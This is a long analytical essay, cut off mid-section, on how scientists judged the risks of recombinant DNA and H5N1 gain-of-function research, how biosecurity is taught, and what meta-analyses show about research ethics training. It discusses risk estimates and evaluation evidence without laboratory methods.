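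By September 1977 Berg was circulating drafts of a public statement among the signers of the moratorium letter. The drafts cited three years of experiments without any sign of harm and the new evidence on K-12, and concluded that the original fear had probably been unwarranted. They also urged Congress not to legislate. Berg (1977) wrote in a covering letter to his colleague Daniel Nathans that the statement might not be needed if the bills before Congress died. The signers may have believed everything in the statement, but they were clearly timing it according to events in Washington.

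The best-known test of the danger came later, when the NIH virologists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the genes of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a weakened strain of K-12. They and their colleagues then gave mice the living bacteria by mouth or injection. Mice catch polyoma from tiny doses, so they should have become infected if the bacteria could pass on a working virus. None of the mice given bacteria that carried the genes on a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, became infected. Some other forms of the recombinant DNA did infect mice when injected, though much less readily than the virus itself.

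Rowe and Martin published these results in March 1979, too late to explain why Berg and Curtiss had changed their minds in 1977. The results also came after the NIH's first major relaxation of its rules, in December 1978, which lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted some altogether. The test may have contributed to later changes in the rules. Talbot reports that the NIH revised them about every three months from then until 1982, relying partly on risk experiments it had funded. Eventually researchers could do most experiments at the lowest level of containment, according to the National Academies.

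Some people did not change their minds. Lewis was the only member of his working group at Asilomar to insist that nobody should combine animal virus DNA until safer bacteria were ready. Berg said in 1997 that Lewis was still concerned about such viruses.

### The critics' case

Science for the People, an organisation of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter to Asilomar saying that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own. The meeting never formally discussed it. Berg had chosen the scientists himself, and the organisers kept to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. That agenda suited experts in laboratory technique, who had no special authority on questions of misuse, such as whether armies should have the technology at all. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* also pointed to financial interests,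 noting that General Electric held three patents in the field and that Stanford and the University of California had applied for others.

The historian Susan Wright found signs of political calculation in the risk experiments too. Grist, an environmental magazine, quotes from a planning meeting transcript she obtained. One scientist admitted that testing known disease-causing bacteria would make more sense scientifically but be a political mistake. Another called the exercise "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Researchers can indeed learn little about stronger strains by testing a weakened one. But Grist goes too far in claiming that awkward results, in which some animals developed tumours, never appeared in a major journal. The team published its tumour tests on hamsters in *Science* in September 1979.

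The scientists could say in their defence that people with much less to gain had reached similar conclusions. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of the board's members had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. Singer, who had helped to raise the alarm in 1973, also defended the guidelines as "quite stringent", and someone could agree with her while still taking the hazard seriously.

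The later record also supports the scientists' conclusion. By 1983, Talbot writes, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without a demonstrated hazard. This is far better evidence than one researcher's uneventful career, because so many experiments should have revealed even a fairly rare danger. But it doesn't show that the scientists were unbiased in 1977, when they had much less evidence, and they may have had a selfish reason for reaching the correct conclusion.

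Berg openly says that speaking first helped the scientists politically. He believes their opponents would otherwise have done so and might have stopped the research. At first the plan seemed to backfire. Time reported that Asilomar set off scare headlines, though the organisers had hoped to calm the public. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

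A meeting in February 2025 for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary had a wider scope. Its roughly 300 participants included ethicists, policy specialists and others who don't work in laboratories. The programme covered biological weapons and newer worries such as mirror life, which means organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

### Bird flu in ferrets

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed nearly half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, produced altered viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The researchers wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which changes in the virus to watch for. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta. *Dangerous for ferrets* (Doherty and Thomas, 2012) reports that it was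 widely discussed there, though not because of safety.

Concern about safety and misuse came largely from outside influenza research. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. In January 2012 about forty influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary pause of 60 days, which they extended to a year. They said they needed time to explain the work's benefits and the precautions they took, but did not concede that it was too dangerous. As far as their public statements show, their beliefs did not change during the pause. They resumed in January 2013, and later that year 22 virologists announced plans for similar experiments on another bird flu virus, H7N9, as Klotz and Sylvester (2014) describe in *The Consequences of a Lab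 Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*.

Two rival groups formed in July 2014. The Cambridge Working Group called for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic viruses until someone had objectively assessed the risks. ZNetwork's *An accident waiting to happen* quotes the group's warning that such viruses pose "substantially increased risks". Scientists for Science replied that researchers could study dangerous germs safely and that the work was essential. At least one prominent virologist, Ian Lipkin of Columbia University, signed both statements. The statements did not strictly contradict each other, since a person can believe that research is generally safe and still want someone to check the riskiest part.

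### One accident record, two estimates

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, tried to put a number on the danger. Marc Lipsitch is an epidemiologist and Thomas Inglesby a specialist in health security. They began with American laboratories licensed to handle dangerous germs, which had reported four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year). That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year. They then multiplied it by the chance that one infected worker would set off a global outbreak, which different models put at anything from 5% to 60%:

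0.2% × 5% = 0.01%  and  0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%

A laboratory working on such a virus for a year would therefore have between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. The published estimate of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths is based on the assumption that 24 to 38% of seven billion people would catch the virus and that 1 to 60% of those infected would die. The lower figure appears to be a mistake, because 24% of seven billion, multiplied by 1%, is about 17 million. The published expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year also fits 17 million better than 2 million.

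Fouchier replied in 2015 with an estimate for his own laboratory, which *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute, compares with the earlier one. He started from the same data, allowed for his laboratory's special precautions and concluded that the laboratory would cause a pandemic about once in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that the NIH hired to assess the risks and benefits, produced a third estimate. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports Gryphon's result for accidents.

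| Estimate | What it covers | Chance of causing a pandemic in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | One laboratory | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Fouchier | His own laboratory | About 0.000000003% |
| Gryphon Scientific | All such research in the United States | 0.002% to 0.1% |

The first two estimates differ by a factor of between 3 million and 33 million, mainly because they treat precautions differently. Lipsitch and Inglesby listed better-equipped laboratories, vaccination and antiviral drugs as reasons why their figure might be too high but did not put numbers on them, whereas Fouchier did. Accounting for a gap that large would take the equivalent of about seven independent precautions that each cut the risk tenfold. Some precautions are likely to fail together. For example, a worker who does not notice an exposure will not report it, take antiviral drugs or stay at home.

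There is also the chance that a calculation leaves something out. Suppose that Fouchier's reasoning has a 99% chance of being right, and that if it is wrong the true risk is 0.01% a year. The overall risk is then at least

1% × 0.01% = 1 in a million per year

which is 33,000 times his estimate. Anyone who is even slightly unsure of the method cannot justify a figure as low as one in 33 billion. This does not make the work unacceptable, because one in a million a year may still be a risk worth taking.

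The higher estimate also has weaknesses. It is based on only four infections, which came from laboratories handling many different germs. It also assumes that a virus that spreads between ferrets would spread readily between people. If there is only a one in ten chance of that, the estimate falls tenfold. Past infections are weak evidence that the risk is lower. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 11 laboratory infections reported in the United States between 2004 and 2010, none of which spread to another person. Even if each had had a 10% chance of spreading, there would have been a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) that none did.

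Gryphon's estimate can help show which side was closer. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that, as of 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses altered to spread through the air between mammals. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, 14 laboratories would together have about a 0.14 to 1.4% chance of causing a pandemic each year. If a quarter of the world's research is American, as *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes, Gryphon's estimate comes to 0.008 to 0.4% a year worldwide. These ranges overlap, although they do not cover exactly the same experiments. If all 14 laboratories were as safe as Fouchier thought his was, they would cause a pandemic about once in 2.4 billion years, a rate far below both ranges.

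None of these estimates includes the risk of misuse, which Lipsitch and Inglesby say many scientists dismiss out of hand. Gryphon judged it about as serious as the risk of accidents.

### Policy without agreement

The biosecurity board made the clearest change of position in the bird flu dispute. In March 2012, after reading revised papers and hearing from the researchers, it reversed its advice and supported full publication. The vote was unanimous for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. His revised paper made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died, which gave some members a factual reason to change their position. But they had been asked what to publish, and a member could vote yes while still thinking that nobody should have done the experiment.

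The experiments themselves also changed few minds about H5N1. Defenders said the experiments had proved that the virus could adapt to spread between mammals. But Peter Palese, an influenza expert who had doubted that H5N1 was a major threat, pointed out that ferrets are not people and considered the question unsettled. Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no effect on governments' preparations for an H5N1 pandemic either.

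In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and a bird flu sample, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH building. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding for such work to pause it voluntarily. The policy may have covered about 18 NIH projects. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the government began to review proposals case by case. During the pause, Ritterson and Casagrande, who worked on the Gryphon study, argued in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017) that laboratories needed much better research on how accidents happen.

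The argument returned with covid-19, because nobody could rule out that a laboratory accident had started the pandemic. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy, but they missed the deadline.

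### Why one dispute ended

The first people to warn about recombinant DNA worked in Berg's field. Pollack knew the viruses and Singer knew the chemistry, so they were hard to dismiss as ignorant of the work. But most of the leading critics of the bird flu experiments were epidemiologists, biosecurity specialists or scientists from other fields. They knew more than influenza virologists about how outbreaks spread and less about daily work in influenza laboratories, which gave each side grounds for discounting the other.

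Evidence could also resolve more of the disagreement in the 1970s. Researchers could test whether K-12 can live in the human gut without endangering anyone, and the answer bore on nearly all the experiments in dispute. No comparable test exists for bird flu. Researchers cannot ethically release an altered virus to see whether it spreads between people, and a laboratory could work for decades without an accident even if the critics' estimates were right.

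The two groups of researchers also had different things to lose. Under the 1974 moratorium, molecular biologists were asked to put off certain experiments for about seven months, and most had plenty of other work to do. For groups that specialised in how flu viruses spread between mammals, a pause threatened a whole line of research, with its grants and trained staff. That gave them a stronger motive to judge the work safe. But the molecular biologists also had a motive to abandon their fears once expensive containment and federal laws became likely, so their change of mind doesn't by itself show that they were open-minded.

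A moratorium can be useful even if nobody changes their mind. It reduces the immediate danger and gives people time to invent safeguards, such as the weakened bacteria that came out of Asilomar. But it can also prevent researchers from finding out whether it was necessary. Fredrickson notes that the experiments scientists feared most were often the ones that would have settled how dangerous they were. Rowe and Martin were able to run such experiments by working at the highest level of containment. From the start, the organisers of a future pause could plan such tests and say which results would lead them to loosen or tighten the restrictions.

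## Teaching life scientists that their research can be misused

The disputes over recombinant DNA and bird flu forced some biologists to think hard about the hazards of their own experiments. Most life scientists have had less reason to, and universities have seldom raised the subject. In the late 2000s, researchers read the online descriptions of 142 life science degree courses at 57 European universities. Nearly half had a module on bioethics, but only three had one on biosecurity (here meaning the prevention of deliberate misuse of biology), and all three were optional. The National Research Council's *Challenges and Opportunities for Education About Dual Use Issues* (2011) reports these figures and similar ones for Japan, where 197 courses had a total of three biosecurity modules.

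Course descriptions can omit topics that lecturers cover in passing. In Japan, 17 of the 24 people who answered follow-up questions did not know the term "dual use" as applied to the life sciences. Yet 94 of the Japanese courses covered the use and potential misuse of science under other names. As with Field's AI experts, a survey that tests vocabulary will probably make scientists look less aware than they are.

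### Seminars in fifty departments

Brian Rappert, a sociologist at Exeter, and Malcolm Dando, a biological weapons specialist at Bradford, questioned scientists in person. Governments were about to discuss codes of conduct for scientists under the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons. Between October 2004 and May 2005, Rappert and Dando ran 25 seminars, nearly all in British universities. By the autumn of 2006 they had run another 25 in the Netherlands, South Africa, the United States and Finland.

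Each session took up an hour of a British department's regular seminar series. On average about 25 people came, for a total of about 600. Many were staff whose departments expected them to attend, so the audiences included people who would not have signed up for a talk on weapons.

Each slide presented a case or a policy and a question for the audience. The main case was an Australian experiment, published in 2001, in which a genetic change to the mousepox virus unexpectedly allowed it to overcome some mice's resistance to the disease. The questions about this case were whether the researchers should have published the result in a scientific journal, whether they should have talked to *New Scientist* about it, and whether they should have done the experiment at all if they had foreseen the danger. Later slides had questions about a national committee to oversee such work.

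The mousepox experiment was famous among biosecurity specialists, but it was unusual for more than a tenth of a seminar audience to have heard of it. Dando and Rappert (2005), in *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences*, analysed recordings of the first 17 seminars. They had never asked participants directly whether the life sciences were adding to the threat from biological weapons, so they inferred participants' views from the discussion. Most of those who touched on the question thought the life sciences were not adding to the threat. They argued that terrorists would use cheap, simple methods and that the research to worry about was in countries with weaker regulation. Nobody explained how advances in biology might help an attacker, even to reject the idea.

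Dando and Rappert concluded that few participants had seriously considered the problem. That is plausible, but people don't always volunteer their arguments. Asking participants directly about probability would have been a better test.

Participants most often dismissed restrictions by saying that science was inevitable, and that if one laboratory held back, another would do the experiment and the result would get out. This claim is about what restraint can achieve, so a person could make it and still think the danger is serious. It also fits badly with another common claim, that publication is fairly safe because a paper seldom contains enough detail for others to repeat the work. If copying is that hard, keeping a method unpublished could delay an attacker for some time.

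The seminar leaders learned to bring out such tensions by asking people about their own assumptions. Early on, they had tried a slide that directly attacked the idea of inevitability, but it tended to end the discussion.

Rappert, Chevrier and Dando conclude in *In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC* that the seminars raised awareness effectively but took too much time to be efficient. They certainly raised awareness in the narrow sense that everyone who attended left knowing about mousepox. But without a control group or follow-up, nobody can say whether anyone's judgment of the risks changed.

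Participants in the American seminars knew much more about biosecurity than the British participants, and nearly all their institutions received money for research on defence against biological attack. Yet the two groups responded in broadly the same way. Knowing more had apparently not made the Americans readier to accept restrictions, although people with such grants also had the most to lose from new rules.

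One British audience, mostly first-year biology students, reversed the usual pattern and favoured limiting publication, giving up some lines of research and imposing regulations. The students had no grants or reputations to protect, which fits the idea that personal interest shapes scientists' views. But they also knew less about the drawbacks of such restrictions. And by then the seminar leaders had spent months refining their questions to challenge sceptics, so an audience without sceptics may have heard mostly one side. One seminar is not enough to show how much each of these factors mattered.

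### Asking for numbers

The National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) came closer to measuring belief. In 2007 the council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) invited 10,000 of the association's life scientists to complete an online questionnaire, and 1,570 of them (15.7%) did so. It asked for the probability of three events in the next five years. According to the National Academies' *Results of the Survey*, the average answers were:

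- 51% for an act of bioterrorism somewhere in the world
- 35% for one in the United States
- 28% for dual-use research helping someone to commit one

The last average is misleading. The median was only 10%, and the most common answers were 5%, 10% and 50%, in that order. Some people write 50% to mean they have no idea, and a few hundred such answers would raise an average a lot. A typical respondent therefore thought the research posed a modest risk. The British seminars still gave a different impression, perhaps partly because it is easier to leave a danger out of a conversation than to write down 0%.

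Respondents who considered their own research dual-use gave much the same estimates of the risk as everyone else, within about three percentage points. This is only weak evidence against motivated reasoning, because anyone inclined to play down the dangers of their research could say that it was not dual-use. A better check comes from the 82 people who said that their experiments fell into one of seven categories that government advisers had singled out for possible review. Their estimates were also close to the average, although almost a third of them did not consider their work dual-use.

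Of the 1,744 people who answered the survey's question about conduct, 260 (15%) said they had changed how they worked because of concerns about misuse. The most common change was to say less about their research in conversation (9%). About 4% had decided against a particular experiment, and a similar share had avoided working with certain people. Among those who considered their research dual-use, 38% had changed something, compared with 11% of the rest.

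Most members of the committee that ran the survey did not expect so many. At a biosecurity conference in 2008, 43 of 59 people guessed that fewer than ten American life scientists had taken such steps. The 15% figure is probably too high for the whole profession, because people who worry about misuse have more reason to answer a questionnaire about it. If none of the scientists who ignored the question had changed anything, the share would be 260 out of 10,000, or 2.6%, but 260 is still far more than most people at the conference had guessed.

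These changes may not have made anyone safer. A few comments expressing hostility towards foreign scientists disturbed the committee, and refusing to work with someone because of their nationality may do harm without reducing the risk. If a course raised the 15% figure, counting changed habits would not show whether it had taught good judgment or suspicion.

### Lectures, online courses and cases

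The simplest way to teach the subject is a lecture on the history of biological weapons, the treaty banning them and a few controversial experiments, usually within a course on ethics or laboratory safety. A lecture can reach many students with few resources, but the lecturer learns little about what they believe. By 2008 the AAAS had identified 14 American universities that offered graduate or professional students programmes on dual-use research, some based on lectures and others on case studies or simulations, but this count doesn't measure what students learned.

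Online courses can reach more people. The University of Bath and the company Biosecure launched a free one in 2018, and more than 6,000 people had taken it by early 2024 (Millett, Dando and Shang, 2024, *Biological Security Education Needs Constant and Systematic Promotion*). That figure shows demand, but it doesn't measure whether the course changed anyone's views. Selection is also a problem, because people who choose such a course probably care about the subject already.

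In a case discussion, students read about a situation and argue about what the people in it should do. The *Biosecurity Bioethics Education Resource* (2025), from the American engineering biology consortium EBRC, contains fictional cases of different lengths, with suggestions for preparation, classroom time and follow-up work. Teachers can use the cases in a separate workshop or add them to an existing course on research conduct. Evaluators could test these materials, but the resource does not show what students gain from them.

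Team-based learning is more structured. Students prepare at home, take a short test alone and then retake it as a team, which makes them defend their answers to one another. The teams then apply what they learned to a realistic problem. The University of Bradford has published a biosecurity handbook based on this method. Teachers get individual and team scores without extra effort, but a team nearly always does better than its average member because it can adopt the best answer in the group. A higher team score is therefore weak evidence of learning, and it doesn't show how students will later judge their own research.

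### Students who examine their own projects

The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM) gives students a real project to assess. Each year, teams of mostly undergraduates design and build a project in synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms for new purposes. Every team must work safely, and the organisers check this through a safety and security programme.

Svenja Vinke and Irina Rais were on a 2018 team that wanted to use biology to break down electronic waste. They realised that someone could misuse the same process to damage working electronics, such as a car's navigation system. While looking into this, they first came across the term "dual-use research of concern" and were upset that nobody had taught them about it (iGEM, *Dual-Use Research Workshops*, 2021).

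In *The Dual-Use Education Gap*, Vinke, Rais and Millett (2022) surveyed life science students to find out how many were unaware that research in their field could be misused. The survey ran between July and September 2018 and received 192 replies from 74 universities in 29 countries. Only 41% of respondents understood the term "dual-use", and more than half said their university did not teach the subject. More than half were also worried about the misuse of biology and keen to learn more. The respondents were not a random sample and may have been more interested in the subject than most students.

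Vinke and Rais then used the results to design a workshop on dual-use research, and helped other 2018 participants run it for their own teams. The workshop encouraged teams to consider biosecurity risks, including in projects that involve no dangerous germs. Export controls and similar rules focus on access to germs, so they would do little about a project like the one on electronic waste.

Vinke and colleagues concluded from the survey and the workshop that universities had failed to make dual-use research part of their teaching. This finding concerns what students had missed, not whether the workshop worked, which would take a control group and a follow-up to determine.

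iGEM began offering its own dual-use workshops in 2021, and there is a little evidence about conduct from that year. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* reports that 15 teams identified dual-use risks in their own projects. One did so after attending an iGEM workshop, and three others had been to similar workshops run by local associations. The other 11 apparently managed without either.

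These figures cannot show whether the workshops helped, because they leave out the teams that identified no risk. If five teams had attended a workshop and four of them found a risk, while 11 of 300 other teams found one, the workshop would look very effective. But if 100 teams had attended and four of them found a risk, while 11 of 200 other teams did, it would look useless. Teams with riskier projects may also be more likely to attend, which would make a useless workshop look effective.

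People can find a risk and still misjudge it. A nervous team, for example, might report a danger that no expert would take seriously. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* compared how 49 recent iGEM participants and 18 specialists assessed up to four real projects each and what they recommended for managing the risks. With groups of that size, the study could reliably detect only large differences between students and specialists, of about d = 0.78 or more. But the method would suit an evaluation of teaching, because it can show whether training brings students closer to the specialists' view, including when that means worrying less. It would not reveal an error that the specialists shared.

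### What evaluators can measure

In *Education and Security*, a 2016 doctoral thesis on biosecurity teaching in several countries, Mancini sorts the possible effects of a course into four levels.

| Level | What changes | How an evaluator might measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Students like the course or find it useful | A questionnaire at the end |
| Learning | Students know or can do more | The same test before and after |
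| Behaviour | Students act differently at work | A check on their projects a year later |
| Result | Misuse becomes less likely or less harmful | A count of incidents over many years |

Mancini gives several examples of students who learned what a course set out to teach, but found that results on behaviour and risk were "still scarce". The reasons are practical. Teachers can measure reaction and learning before the course ends, but to measure behaviour they must find people who have moved to other laboratories, and many of those people will never work on anything that could be misused. Attacks with biological weapons are so rare that no one could show that a course had reduced their number, even if it had prevented one.

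Students may also be satisfied with a course that taught them the wrong thing. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* explains that advocates want education both to make scientists aware that others could misuse their work and to create a culture of responsibility. A test of facts can show whether a course has achieved the first aim, but it is weak evidence of the second, because a researcher can know every article of the treaty and still think that misuse is somebody else's concern.

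Evaluators could come closer to measuring behaviour by giving former students a realistic project and recording whether they notice a problem, how likely they think it is and whether they would ask for advice. This would still test what people do when they know they are being watched, but a follow-up a year later would at least distinguish lasting change from the short-term effect of the course.

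### Low awareness after twenty years

Teaching has not yet made awareness of misuse widespread among life scientists. In *Unmet Expectations*, a 2025 study of life scientists' views, 70% of participants had received training that focused on laboratory accidents, but only 13% had received any on deliberate misuse and 7% on the risks of releasing information. Opatowski (2025), in *Biorisk Governance*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, also describes a widespread lack of awareness. The report outlines seven approaches to biosecurity education and a plan for including the subject in life science teaching.

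Awareness that research can be misused varies by field. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, on a Swiss initiative, found it greatest among people who worked with dangerous infectious agents and among some synthetic biologists, who already discussed misuse with their colleagues. Scientists in other fields thought their colleagues and students knew little about misuse. Nathan and Hyams warned that such impressions of colleagues can be wrong, but the graduate students in Switzerland also said their own courses had left the subject out.

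Millett and colleagues conclude that the efforts so far have been too scattered and short-lived, and that governments should fund them steadily. By their count, a group of governments that works to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction spent more than $1.6 billion on biological security between 2017 and 2022. Only seven of its 311 projects focused mainly on teaching students or young professionals about dual-use research and responsibility, and those seven cost less than $4 million, under 0.25% of the total.

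The number of people taught supports their argument. The Rappert and Dando seminars eventually numbered 90, across 13 countries. If each drew 25 people, they reached 2,250, and the online course adds about 6,000. Together that is less than 6% of the 145,760 life scientists with doctorates who were working in the United States alone in 2003. There have been many other courses, but teaching on this scale could work well for those who received it and still leave the profession's average awareness almost unchanged. Every year some of the people who were taught retire, and new students arrive who know nothing of the subject.

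So twenty years of low awareness show neither that teaching fails nor that more of it would succeed. Millett and colleagues also have a stake in the answer, because Dando ran the original seminars and Kathryn Millett works for Biosecure, which helped to create the online course. They may still be right, and they acknowledge that the quality and effects of many programmes are hard to assess. Their evidence that awareness remains low includes the iGEM survey, which was published in 2022 but describes students in 2018.

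### Costs of teaching the subject

Teaching people about misuse could give someone the idea. Participants in the Rappert and Dando seminars said that publicity might attract people with bad intentions as well as prompt others to take precautions. Perhaps nine in ten people at a lecture on the mousepox case will not have heard of it before. The extra danger is probably small, since the experiment has been public since 2001. An audience can also debate whether to publish it without being given laboratory details, and fictional cases can be even less specific.

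The risk is greater when students look for new ways to misuse new projects, as they do in iGEM, because they may find one that nobody has thought of. Teams usually describe their work on public websites, so an exercise meant to improve safety could lead them to publish a description of the hazard. Organisers can reduce this risk by asking teams to report their concerns privately to a safety reviewer.

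Scientists may also resent the teaching. Many British participants in the seminars thought universities already had too many regulations. In three of the seven South African seminars, the audience was overwhelmingly critical of the proposed controls, and some people suggested that the visitors had come to promote an American preoccupation with bioterrorism. In the 2007 survey, 68% of respondents supported more lectures and materials on dual-use research for students, and 86% thought the head of a laboratory should take responsibility for training its staff, but only 55% thought institutions should make training mandatory. Scientists seem to accept this teaching more readily from colleagues than from administrators, although people who resent the subject were probably less likely to complete the survey.

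Rappert and Dando limited resentment by keeping their opinions to themselves, but this often left them unsure whether to correct factual mistakes, because frequent corrections would have turned the discussion back into a lecture. Participants could therefore have left with unchallenged misconceptions, which is a serious drawback for a course that aims at accurate risk judgments.

Voluntary courses avoid resentment but mainly reach the willing. In the Netherlands, the organisers hoped to hold at least eight seminars but held only four, even though the national academy of sciences endorsed them and supplied contacts. Rappert and colleagues suspect that the people they contacted did not think the subject was relevant to them, and those may be the people a course needs to reach. Compulsory training would reach them, but it could turn the subject into another form to fill in.

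One way round this is to add the teaching to something scientists already have to do. iGEM could test this, because every team must already consider safety. Its organisers could randomly assign teams to attend a workshop either before they design their projects or after the competition. Specialists who did not know which teams had attended could then judge how well each team had assessed the risks of its own project. The trial would need about 100 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.4. A second assessment a year later, on an unfamiliar project, would show whether the students had kept what they learned.

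## Research ethics training and what its evaluations show

Few life scientists have been taught how their research could be misused, but many have had to take a course in research ethics. In the early 1990s, after serious cases of scientific misconduct, American funders and regulators began to require this training for researchers who received grants. The courses typically cover experiments on people and animals, data handling, authorship, and relations between supervisors and students. Teachers of these courses have tested them far more often than teachers of dual-use courses have tested theirs, sometimes with control groups, so there is better evidence about what research ethics courses can change.

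### Combining small studies

Most evaluations cover one course and a few dozen students, too few to measure a modest effect reliably. A meta-analysis combines many such studies. The analysts first convert each result to a common unit, usually the effect size d. They then take an average that gives more weight to larger studies, because chance distorts those less. Suppose that one course raised scores by 0.8 among 20 students and another by 0.2 among 180. The simple average is 0.5, but weighting by the number of students gives

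(0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 180) ÷ 200 = 0.26

In practice, the weights depend on how precise each estimate is. When courses really differ in how well they work, analysts make the weights more equal, because a large study of one course provides little evidence about the others. Pooling reduces the influence of chance, but it can't correct a flaw that the studies share, and the average is hard to interpret if the studies measured different things.

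In 2009 Alison Antes and colleagues pooled 26 evaluations of ethics teaching in the sciences and found a modest benefit overall. Separate seminars did better than ethics lessons inside existing courses. Courses also did better if they were interactive and let people practise decisions on realistic cases. In 2017 Watts and colleagues pooled 66 studies with 10,069 participants and found larger effects. Teaching may have improved, but the mix of tests may also have changed. Results depend heavily on the test used. In the 2017 analysis the average effect was 0.78 on tests of knowledge, 0.39 on tests of moral reasoning and 0.25 on tests of moral judgment.

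In the same analysis, courses of less than 8 hours had an average effect of 0.61, while those of 16 hours or more had an average effect of only 0.39. Differences in what was tested may explain this. Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training*, suggest that evaluators of short courses more often test facts, which students learn quickly, while evaluators of long courses more often test reasoning, which develops slowly.

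They therefore analysed each outcome separately. They also left out 36 of the 66 studies from 2017 because these were not about research ethics (some were about nurses' professional ethics). Their own analysis covers 30 studies, which gave 75 effect sizes.

| Outcome | What the tests covered | Average effect (d) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Recalling rules, facts and procedures | 0.64 | 1,086 |
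| Judgment | Justifying a decision with ethical reasons | 0.41 | 803 |
| Attitude | Endorsing the norms of responsible research | 0.46 | 184 |
| Sensitivity | Noticing that a situation raises an ethical problem | 0.42 | 407 |
| Behaviour | Actual or planned conduct, moral courage, confidence in one's ability to act | 0.69 | 121 |

The average across all 75 results was 0.52, which is respectable for a short course and would put the typical trained person above about 70% of untrained people.

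The figure for behaviour, 0.69, is the largest in the table and the least informative. It comes from five results with about 24 participants each, and the true average could plausibly lie between 0.36 and 1.03. The category also includes what people planned to do and how confident they felt. One measure was whether people had answered a questionnaire carelessly. In the 2006 meta-analysis of intentions, behaviour changed only a little over half as much as intentions did, so 0.69 would be a poor guide to what happens in a laboratory.

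### Practice against discussion

Research ethics teachers usually have students discuss cases. Half of the 99 European teachers who answered a 2019 survey thought this was the best approach. Katsarov and colleagues tested that belief by sorting courses into three kinds. Theoretical courses gave students no concrete problems. Deliberative courses had them reason about concrete problems but left out the emotions and pressures that affect people's decisions. Practical courses also covered those emotions and pressures.

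If a supervisor tells a doctoral student to drop inconvenient data, a deliberative class might debate whether the student has a duty to report the instruction. In a practical class, each person might play the student, who needs the supervisor's reference to get a job, and work out what to say at the next meeting.

| Kind of course | Knowledge | Judgment | Attitude, sensitivity and behaviour combined |
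|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 0.53 | Too few studies | 0.30 |
| Deliberative | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Practical | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Practical courses had about twice the average effect of deliberative ones on knowledge, and nearly five times the effect on judgment (0.63 compared with 0.13), the skill that case discussion is supposed to develop. An effect of 0.63 would put the average student above about 74% of untrained people. An effect of 0.13 would put the student above 55%, and the analysis could not rule out an effect of zero for deliberative courses. The average effect on judgment was also larger in courses that used role play (0.62) than in those that used case discussion (0.33) or set reading (0.28), although many courses used several methods and so count towards more than one average.

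These courses were not randomly assigned to teaching methods, so teachers who run role plays may be more enthusiastic or better trained, and too few studies described their teachers for Katsarov and colleagues to check. When they adjusted for other features of the courses, the advantage of practical over deliberative teaching on judgment rose from 0.50 to 1.10. But they chose that statistical model from hundreds of candidates, and with only 23 results to fit, some model was likely to fit well by luck. The direction of the finding is more believable than its size, because practical courses did better on every outcome, even when the analysts removed individual studies.

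A different analysis sorted 330 ethics courses into eight types by content, methods and activities. Courses built around general discussion had an average effect size of 0.31, and those that taught students to adhere to norms had 0.37. Training in how professionals make decisions had 0.50. Training in the rules of a specific field had 0.46, so teaching rules isn't necessarily ineffective. The differences between types are modest, since the average student scores above 62% of untrained people after a course with an effect size of 0.31 and above 69% after one with 0.50.

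Katsarov and colleagues found that students who applied ethical guidelines to cases learned more facts than those who met the guidelines only briefly (an effect of 0.81 against 0.43). On judgment, however, the three courses with no guidelines had an average effect of 1.08, compared with 0.37 for the 16 that had students apply them. Three courses are too few to support a firm conclusion. The difference may arise because people resist conclusions they did not reach themselves, or because students who receive the answer first put less effort into working it out. Rappert and Dando had a similar experience in their biosecurity seminars, where a slide that attacked a common assumption tended to end the discussion.

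### What may inflate the effects

Some of the studies had no control group. Katsarov and colleagues found signs that these overestimate the benefit, especially for knowledge.

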